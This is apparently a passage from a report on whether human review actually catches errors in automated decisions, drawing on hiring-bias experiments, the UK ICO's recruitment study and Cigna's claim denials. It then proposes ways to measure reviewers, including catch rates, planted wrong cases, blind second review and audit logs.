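*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct racial bias in hiring recommendations. In a simulated task, 528 people in the United States had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The researchers gave these four work histories of similar quality and made the fifth candidate plainly unqualified.

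Each participant first chose without AI, then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers simulated all of them. The moderate bias matched preferences that they had measured in three real language models, while the severe bias meant recommending only White candidates or only non-White ones. For well-paid jobs, the results were:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
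|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices were almost identical to its recommendations. In a press release quoted by HR Dive, Wilson said that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious, but judging from the table, people showed little resistance to obvious bias too. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-White ones.

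The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could use the AI's recommendation as a tie-breaker without choosing a noticeably worse candidate. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers can pass on a bias, but not that they would reject an excellent applicant in favour of a weak one. Many participants were also careless. They chose the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended, in 345 of 2,300 trials (15%), which the researchers excluded.

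The result is still a serious problem for anyone relying on review to prevent discrimination. Bias often appears only as a pattern across many decisions, so a recruiter who reads one file at a time is even less likely to notice it than these participants, who saw the candidates side by side.

### Professionals who ignored good advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, obtained a very different result in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between applicants in 12 pairs.

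The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding numbers and had decided how much of a loan to repay. Professionals in the hiring version earned more if the person they chose had solved more sums, and those in the lending version earned more if the person had repaid more. The experiment therefore had a measure of whether a choice was good, which Wilson and colleagues' experiment lacked.

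One group decided without recommendations. A second received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. A third received them from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, warned them that the generic one could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

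Participants paid little attention to either model. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. They earned no more than the group that had no AI, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

This weak influence still changed who got chosen. Without AI, participants favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model turned it into discrimination against women and also led to discrimination against Italians. Despite the warning, participants were no less willing to follow the discriminatory model than the fair one. They had one good reason to follow it, because it was also more accurate, at about 91% against 85% in the researchers' own validation. But they did not filter out its discrimination, as an employer might count on its recruiters to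 do.

In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals explained how they made such decisions. They put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software. They also complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well, which left them unable to tell whether their overrides helped.

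### Why reviewers do better in some settings

The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Wilson and colleagues recruited members of the public, gave them little time, and had them choose between candidates of equal quality. Gaudeul and colleagues recruited professionals, paid them for good choices, and asked them to state their preferences before they saw any recommendation. Someone who has just written down that education matters most has a reason to disagree with software that gives income the most weight.

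Earlier research suggests that independent information greatly helps reviewers catch wrong decisions. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scored the risk to each child. A technical fault caused some scores to be wrong. Staff were less likely to follow those scores, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override the tool. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had grounds for doubting a score that didn't fit. A recruiter who sees only "41 points" has no such information to check the score against.

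Whether a reviewer helps also depends on the relative skill of the person and the software. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people outperformed the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI outperformed people. It also did worse on decision tasks than on tasks that involved creating something. The AI in these experiments is old, so the averages are a poor guide to today's systems, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that adding a reviewer can only help.

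Expertise gives reviewers only limited protection against following wrong advice from AI. In Wilson and colleagues' exploratory analysis, experience of hiring made no difference to how far people followed the AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 44 doctors who had all taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for the others, even though the doctors could have reached the right diagnosis from the case notes.

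Money alone doesn't solve the problem either, since Gaudeul and colleagues' participants left some of it unclaimed. Neither of the two hiring experiments compared short reviews with long ones, so they can't show how many minutes a recruiter needs. Anthropic's experiment with its coding agent suggests that long sessions make reviewers less reliable, since testers refused fewer dangerous commands the more requests they had seen.

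### What employers report and what the UK regulator saw

Most companies that use AI say that people check it. The figures quoted earlier, 84% that check outputs and 67% that check them significantly, come from a survey for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), described in its *AI Adoption Research Report*. Interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025 and asked for the person responsible for technology. According to Technopolis, one of the firms that ran the survey, 16% of the businesses used AI, and only those answered the question about checking.

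That question covered AI output of every kind, so a manager who rewrites an AI-drafted advertisement counts as checking in the same way as a recruiter who reopens a rejection. Marketing and administration are the most common uses in DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*. A head of technology who answers the survey may also not know what recruiters do with their queue. The survey measured whether respondents believe checking happens, but did not measure how often it finds a mistake.

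The ICO's recruitment study, *Recruitment rewired*, draws on voluntary talks with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of these employers said their tools only supported decisions. Managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand, which the employers regarded as meaningful human involvement.

The ICO saw evidence that managers were often unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, and that employers couldn't consistently demonstrate how they prevented excessive reliance on scores when there were many applications. In one case study, a tool marked candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review everyone, but he concentrated on the green candidates, looked at some of the amber ones and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated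 decisions.

This pattern matters more than a general lack of effort because the manager focused on the wrong files. Anyone the software wrongly rejected is among the red candidates. A manager who spends 50 hours on green candidates and ten minutes on red ones can truthfully report significant checking and still catch almost none of the wrong rejections.

The study found that review was often superficial, but it wasn't an audit and the ICO didn't count how many rejections were wrong, so it doesn't show how many people were harmed. The ICO now expects the companies that build these tools to re-examine their design and marketing as well. By the day it published the report, 16 companies had acted on its recommendations, according to MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026).

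Some employers say they reject applicants without any human review. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely. Wilson and colleagues cite another survey, in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review in 2024. The surveys used different respondents and methods, so their results don't establish a trend.

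### Cigna: 300,000 denials in two months

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, an American health insurer, reviews claims at high volume. Its PxDx process compares a patient's test or treatment with the diagnosis. If the combination isn't on Cigna's list of accepted pairings, the software flags the claim for denial and a company doctor signs off on the denial. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds.

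According to internal records the reporters saw, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000. Former employees said doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files, and the doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared.

The process also increased the number of claims Cigna denied. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed it, explained that a proper review could cost more than paying a small bill. Once a sign-off cost almost nothing, denying these claims became worthwhile. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. A token review can therefore leave the affected person worse off than no process, because the company would otherwise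 have paid.

Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. One doctor appealed after Cigna denied his claim for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the claimant's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to detect one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. In this one case, the second internal reviewer did not catch the first reviewer's mistake.

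Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it had built the process to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It added that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care. In *Kisting-Leung*, a proposed class action in California, Cigna said in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that its doctors consider the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Cigna also disputes the 1.2-second figure.

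Neither account establishes how many denials were wrong. Muney said that the process identified claims that Cigna had a right to reject, and that may be true of many of them. But if the reported pace is even roughly right, the doctors had time only to repeat the software's comparison of codes, and could hardly have found a patient whose circumstances justified an unusual test.

The courts haven't settled the matter. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims against Cigna for denied benefits but let those for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continue (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). By 24 August 2026, when the two sides filed their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties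 proposed that the plaintiffs ask for class status by 29 October and that Cigna reply by 11 January 2027. The trial was then scheduled for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### Which remedies work

The evidence that **explanations** help reviewers is weak. Gaudeul and colleagues explained every recommendation, and participants still ignored good advice and followed discriminatory advice. Their experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't measure the explanations' effect. Vaccaro and colleagues compared studies with and without explanations and found no significant difference in how well people and AI performed together. Wilson and colleagues' survey of earlier work is slightly more hopeful, because explanations seem to help more when the task is difficult.

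**Training** has produced small or uncertain effects. Before choosing candidates, some of Wilson and colleagues' participants took an implicit association test, which some employers use in bias training. The test measures how quickly a person links, say, a racial group with high status. Taking it beforehand appeared to raise the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed older research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. That may not hold for every kind of training, since showing a recruiter 20 real files that the software got wrong is quite different from telling her to be careful.

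People rely less on software when they have to judge a case first or wait for its suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which is a problem for vendors whose customers choose software partly for how pleasant it is to use.

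Reviewers can rely less on an AI without judging better. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who recorded their own view first agreed less often with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. In the hiring example, having reviewers record their view first could raise both the catch rate and the false reversal rate. An employer would benefit only if the extra corrections were worth more than the extra mistakes.

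**Accountability** helps when reviewers must answer for the quality of their decisions. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. In the Polish employment offices, by contrast, staff expected scrutiny of their corrections and rarely made any. Cigna's scorecards, as ProPublica describes them, counted how many cases doctors cleared, regardless of whether the decisions were correct.

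The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends written guidelines on overriding the AI, continuous monitoring, and giving reviewers data on their own performance. All three respond to requests professionals made in interviews. They are sensible proposals, but the experiment didn't test any of them.

### Does a weak safeguard do harm?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes the best-known case against rules like DPP-350. Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He concluded from this that a promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable, so an organisation adopts software that it would otherwise have had to fix or reject. When the system does harm, the organisation can blame the person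 who was supposed to be watching.

Cigna's critics say that a doctor's signature on a denial letter suggests a medical judgment, and that a patient who sees it may decide there is no point in arguing.

Green wanted public bodies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, with public scrutiny before they adopt the algorithm. He didn't propose simply removing the reviewer. A company could apply much the same requirements in its release process.

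Defenders of human review reply that average accuracy is too narrow a test. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) connects oversight with accountability and empathy as well as the correction of bias. A rejected applicant may reasonably want someone to answer for the decision, even if that person would have made the same one. This argument supports review only when the reviewer examines each case, since someone who has signed 50 refusals in ten seconds can't explain any of them.

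Requiring human review might also improve software before anyone uses it. A vendor that must give recruiters reasons they can check has to build a model that can supply them, and may discover while building it that a reason like "low match with role" means nothing. The experiments can't detect this benefit because they gave people a finished system. Nobody seems to have measured it, so its size is a matter of judgment.

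A third reply is that reviewers who add little on ordinary files may still catch the rare one where the software has plainly misread the facts. The Allegheny County study provides some support for this. An average over thousands of files can hide the benefit, but catching such an error may decide whether an applicant gets a job.

Green and his critics could agree that a vendor should keep the override, because without it nobody can correct an error that someone notices. They could also agree that the vendor shouldn't use the override to justify a higher error rate in the software until it has evidence that reviewers catch those errors.

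### When the software is more accurate than the reviewer

As software improves, a reviewer has fewer wrong decisions to correct and more correct ones to reverse by mistake. Review reduces the total number of wrong outcomes only if p·c is greater than (1 − p)·f, where p is the software's error rate, c the catch rate and f the false reversal rate. For this to hold, p must be above f / (c + f), which is about 3.2% under the earlier assumptions of c = 0.6 and f = 0.02.

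| 600 proposed rejections a day | Software wrong in 5% | Software wrong in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections without review | 30 | 6 |
| Corrected by reviewers | 18 | 3.6 |
| Correct rejections wrongly reversed | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Wrong outcomes after review | 23.4 | 14.3 |

At an error rate of 1%, review more than doubles the number of wrong outcomes. But a wrong rejection, which may deprive an applicant of the job, is more serious than an unnecessary interview, which takes an hour of the employer's time. A company that cares mainly about applicants could accept 12 unnecessary interviews to prevent three or four wrong rejections, but it should do so knowing that a second look doesn't always improve accuracy.

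The catch rate would probably also fall below 60%, because a recruiter who finds one error in 100 files has even less reason to stay alert than one who finds five. Anthropic responded to its testers' poor catch rate by handing most of the checking to another automated system. That may suit a coding agent, but a significant decision checked only by another automated system is still solely automated, and the second system may share some of the first model's errors.

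Employers should also be careful about claims that hiring software outperforms recruiters. Gaudeul and colleagues could show that following the AI paid better because they knew how many sums every applicant had solved. An employer never sees how the people it rejected would have done the job. If it measures accuracy by comparing the software's decisions with those of past recruiters, a high score may mean only that the software has learned the recruiters' mistakes.

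A recruiter who is less accurate than the software overall can still improve on its decisions when she has information the software lacks. She can read an attachment the software couldn't open, phone an applicant about a career gap, or hear an applicant's objection after a refusal. When the software is very accurate, an employer will usually prevent more wrong rejections by giving recruiters an hour for each of ten such files than a minute for each of 600.

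## How intervention is tested before release and monitored in use

A tester can check an override button in a minute by pressing it. Finding out whether recruiters will press it for the right applicants takes much longer. The clearest published procedure for doing so is in Microsoft's 2022 standard, where requirements A5.4 to A5.7 give a product team four steps:

1. Under A5.4, the team writes down how it will evaluate whether people can carry out each oversight function "in realistic conditions of system use", and which metrics it will use.
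2. Under A5.5, it sets the criteria that the product must meet for release.
3. Under A5.6, it runs the test on a near-release version and documents the results.
4. Under A5.7, if the product misses a criterion, the team draws up a plan for managing the gap until it can close it. It consults the people who reviewed its impact assessment and, for sensitive uses, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI.

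For the hiring feature, realistic conditions would mean recruiters working through a normal day's 60 files with the usual interruptions. A test with ten files in a quiet room would make the product look better than it is. Testing "each oversight function" means testing each overseer's task separately, because a recruiter who spots one misread diploma may not notice that the software misreads all of them. *Meaningful Human Intervention* and Microsoft's standard both concern more than one kind of overseer. In a hiring example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the person assessing an applicant can ignore the AI's evaluation, while those who oversee the whole system can issue a warning or stop the AI.

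A missed criterion doesn't block the release, because A5.7 requires only a plan. A good plan might keep "send automatically" locked until recruiters pass the test, but a weak one that only promises a better manual could also count. The 2022 text requires teams to decide how often to repeat their tests of whether people can interpret the system. A5.6 doesn't require this for tests of human control, so a team could run those only once.

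Microsoft's account of its 2026 revision doesn't show whether these four requirements remain, but it does describe new tools that turn written policies for AI agents into repeatable tests. Such a tool could confirm that an agent stops and waits for approval, but not that the person approving would notice a mistake.

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) places possible tests on a scale from checklists to experiments in which overseers work with a system for a set period. Experiments give better evidence but require people who know how to run user studies, which is presumably why Microsoft recommends assigning user researchers to design them. In *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) asks organisations for a test plan with a sampling method, a sample size, a target accuracy and an acceptable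 tolerance, but lets them choose the numbers.

### Six measures

| Measure | Definition | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (c) | Share of wrong automated decisions that reviewers correct | How many correct decisions they spoil |
| False reversal rate (f) | Share of correct automated decisions that they wrongly change | How many errors they leave alone |
| Override rate | Share of reviewed decisions that they change | Whether the changes were right |
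| Review time | Time between opening a file and answering | Whether the reviewer was reading |
| Agreement between reviewers | Share of files on which two people independently give the same answer | Errors that both make |
| Remaining error rate | Share of outcomes that are wrong after review | Whether the software or the reviewer caused them |

The override rate is the easiest to collect, since the software already records every change. The catch rate and the false reversal rate are harder because someone has to know the right answer. If e is the software's error rate (p in the earlier formulas), the measures fit together like this:

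```
override rate        = e·c + (1 − e)·f
remaining error rate = e·(1 − c) + (1 − e)·f
```

As before, review reduces errors only if e·c is greater than (1 − e)·f.

### Three reviewers with the same override rate

In the hiring example, the software proposes 600 rejections a day, and 5% of them are wrong. The table shows what would happen if each of three reviewers handled such a batch.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
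|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (c) | 60% | 98% | 0% |
| False reversal rate (f) | 2% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Wrong rejections corrected, out of 30 | 18 | 29.4 | 0 |
| Correct rejections wrongly reversed, out of 570 | 11.4 | 0 | 29.6 |
| Override rate | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Wrong outcomes after review | 23.4 | 0.6 | 59.6 |

All three reviewers change about 29 decisions, but Reviewer B removes nearly every error, while Reviewer C almost doubles the number of errors. An employer whose dashboard displays only override rates therefore can't tell whether its review works.

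A low override rate can prove that review is failing. Not every override corrects an error, so the share of errors that reviewers catch can't be higher than the override rate divided by the machine's error rate. If 5% of proposed rejections are wrong and reviewers change only 1% of all proposed rejections, they catch at most a fifth of the errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. In its extreme case, an operator never overrides a machine known to make mistakes, and so isn't reviewing at all.

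The comparison requires an estimate of e that doesn't come from the same reviewers. If the employer counts only the errors its recruiters report, the software will appear to make no errors when the recruiters miss them all.

### Planted wrong cases

An employer can directly measure how often reviewers catch errors by putting cases with a known wrong result into their queue. *Meaningful Human Intervention* calls this mystery shopping and suggests repeating it regularly. For example, a tester creates an application with a valid forklift certificate, sets the system's proposal to "reject: no forklift certificate found" and records whether the recruiter reverses it.

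A test with 100 planted errors gives only a rough estimate of the reviewers' catch rate. If they catch 60, the 95% interval for their true catch rate runs from roughly 50% to 69%. At those rates, on an ordinary day with 30 wrong rejections, they would correct about 15 to 21.

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% |
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
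| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

A team that requires a catch rate of at least 60% for release would therefore need about 70 catches out of 100 for the whole interval to lie above 60%. Ten planted cases per recruiter are far too few to compare recruiters. The intervals also assume that every case is independent, so 100 cases read by one tired recruiter are weak evidence of how her colleagues would perform.

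The test also needs known correct cases, and more of them, because most of the software's decisions are correct. If reviewers wrongly reverse 2 of 100 correct rejections, the interval for f is about 0.6% to 7%. With 570 correct rejections a day, that range means about 3 to 40 unnecessary interviews daily.

After a few weeks, reviewers may recognise planted cases by signs such as an applicant with no earlier emails or a diploma that is absurdly easy to read. Planted errors work better when they are modelled on mistakes the software has really made, including subtle ones. Adding 30 planted errors a day to the 30 real ones would nearly double the share of wrong proposals, and people look harder when errors are common. Adding three a day would barely change the share, but the employer would then need about seven weeks to collect 100.

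The test must not harm anyone. Changing a real applicant's result from "interview" to "reject" to see whether the recruiter notices would be reckless, because she may miss the change. The tester should plant invented or thoroughly anonymised applications instead. Each should carry a mark that the reviewer can't see, and the code that sends results should refuse any case with that mark. Planted cases also shouldn't take up interview slots, enter the training data or count in the hiring statistics. The vendor is better placed than the employer to build this, because an employer can't easily add hidden cases to someone else's software.

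Planted cases should enter the process before the step that decides which files a person sees. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a proposal for measuring how far AI companies leave checking to AI, counts the planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. The same reasoning applies to hiring. If the software sends a recruiter only half of the wrong rejections and she catches 60% of those, the whole process catches 30%, but a test that put every planted case directly in her queue would give a rate of 60%.

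The same proposal splits the delay before a correction into the time until a monitor flags the problem, the time until someone reviews it and the time until someone fixes it. If delay were not measured, an employer that corrects a rejection three days after filling the post would score as well as one that corrects it within the hour.

### A blind second review

Planted cases contain only errors that somebody thought of. To find others, a second recruiter can review a random sample of real decisions without seeing the software's proposal or the first recruiter's decision. Reviewing 15 files a day at six minutes each takes an hour and a half, and covers 300 files over 20 working days. If Reviewer A handled the batch, 3.9% of the outcomes would still be wrong, so the sample would contain about 12 wrong outcomes, enough to estimate the remaining error rate at between roughly 2% and 7%.

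The sample should include a larger share of changed decisions than a random sample would. Reviewer A changes only 29 files a day, but 39% of those changes are mistakes, compared with about 2% of her confirmations. The employer can sample the two groups separately and weight the results by the size of each group. It needs to sample both because checking only the changes would miss the 12 wrong rejections she confirmed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

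Raw agreement between the two recruiters can mislead. If each rejects 95% of applicants at random, they will agree on about 90.5% of the files without reading any. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by measuring the share of possible agreement beyond chance that the recruiters reach. At the same rejection rates, 93% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement.

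The second recruiter can also make mistakes, so a disagreement doesn't prove there was an error. A third person should settle it using the employer's written criteria. If experienced recruiters keep disagreeing, the criteria may be too vague for anyone to call the software wrong.

Reviewers should also receive some files with no proposal, as *Meaningful Human Intervention* suggests. Doing this regularly gives them the practice that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* says they need to remain able to do the task unaided. A recruiter who has spent two years confirming suggestions may have become worse at judging an application herself.

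### What the log should contain

An auditor who arrives six months later has only the records to go on. The log should let her answer at least these questions:

| The auditor's question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| What did the software propose, and why? | Input data, proposal, reasons, confidence score, model version and settings |
| What could the reviewer see? | The screen's contents and the attachments she opened |
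| What did she do? | Her identity, the times she opened and answered the case, her answer and her reason |
| What happened to the applicant? | The final outcome, every message sent and any later correction |
| Did the applicant object? | Her request, any views she gave, the new decision and whether it changed the result |
| Was the process itself altered? | Changes to thresholds or permissions, and each use of the stop control |

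The row on objections follows ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems*, guidance that predates the UK's new rules. *Human review* says organisations should log reviewers' decisions and the considerations behind them, including the reasons for any override. Confirmations need the same care as overrides, because when reviewers miss an error, they confirm the faulty decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring reviewers to document why they agree as well as why they disagree.

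Vendors can also use the log to keep reviewers' errors out of the next version of the software. The ICO warns that reviewers can introduce errors into a system's future decisions. All of Reviewer C's changes are wrong, so a model retrained on them would learn to invite the wrong people. Changes should pass a second review before the vendor adds them to the training data.

### Limits on watching the reviewers

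Each entry about a decision also records information about an employee. *Meaningful Human Intervention* warns that monitoring can have a chilling effect and make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm, as the Polish employment offices found. The employer needs to know when a recruiter opened a file and what she answered, but it doesn't need webcam pictures, keystrokes or a record of her breaks.

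On SAP's community site, Abhishek_Pant01 recommends restricting access to logs by role, keeping them for a period that matches the risk and never letting them lead to monitoring without consent. A recruiter, like an applicant, cannot freely refuse consent, so it is more useful to tell her in advance what the log records, who reads it and what they may use it for. She should know that some cases are planted, but not which ones. Managers could see the team's overall results, while individual results go to the recruiter and her trainer.

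The log contains rejected applicants' applications, so the employer should delete the entries once the period for complaints and legal claims has passed, and keep only the totals.

### When the numbers should prompt action

| Signal | A possible trigger in the hiring example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Very short reviews | Median below one minute, when practice files took five | Hold the refusals and have someone else read a sample |
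| Near-total agreement | Under 1% changed in a week, with 5% known to be wrong | Check the confirmed files, the workload and any pressure to agree |
| One reviewer far from the rest | Twice the team's override rate on randomly assigned files | Review her decisions again before drawing conclusions |
| Missed planted cases | Catch rate clearly below the release criterion | Reduce the workload, change the screen or retrain |
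| Successful objections | Several reversals for the same reason | Search for others with the same error and correct the software |
| Grave or frequent mistakes | A whole group wrongly rejected | Stop the feature and process applications by hand |

The thresholds are illustrative, and an employer should set its own from its test results. The responses to successful objections and serious mistakes follow ICO guidance, under which an organisation may need to suspend the system. *Human review* also suggests agreeing in advance on a fallback and how long it can be used while developers fix the fault. An employer with no spare recruiters will be reluctant to stop the system.

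Average review times can hide the pattern the ICO saw in recruitment, where a manager concentrated on candidates marked green and only glanced at the red ones. A manager who spends 15 minutes on each of 20 green files and ten seconds on each of 40 red ones averages about five minutes per file, although the median is ten seconds. Monitoring should therefore report review times separately for each colour or score band.

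A trigger also needs to be based on enough files. Reviewer A changes 4.9% of decisions on average, but on a day with 60 files she has about a 5% chance of changing none. In a team of ten reviewers like her, this would happen to someone about every other day. Over a week of 300 files, it would be almost impossible for her to change none by chance.

Near-total agreement also has legal consequences. Data Protection Report, a legal blog, summarises 2019 ICO advice that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. Their decisions may count as solely automated. If so, the organisation needs to review the affected applications properly or provide the legal safeguards, rather than just warn the recruiter.

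Penalizing reviewers for crossing a threshold would make the measure unreliable. A recruiter who knows she will be penalized for changing fewer than 1% of decisions can reverse a few at random, which would make her like Reviewer C. If short review times count against her, she can leave files open while she does something else. *Meaningful Human Intervention* therefore treats the override rate as a starting point for investigation.

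### What vendors publish

Vendors publish little about whether people catch their products' mistakes. Microsoft's counts of pre-release reviews measure only how much checking its own staff did. For Copilot Health, which answers health questions, Microsoft consulted more than 250 clinicians, as well as everyday users, about clarity, helpfulness and safety. This was a serious test of the product, but it did not involve planting wrong answers and counting how many people noticed them.

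The closest figure to a published catch rate comes from Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands in its coding agent. No vendor of hiring software appears to have released a comparable figure. Before buying, a customer can still ask for the catch rate, the number of planted cases, the workload during the test and the false reversal rate. If the vendor has tested only whether the override button works, the customer will have to measure the catch rate and false reversal rate itself, preferably before rejecting any applicants.
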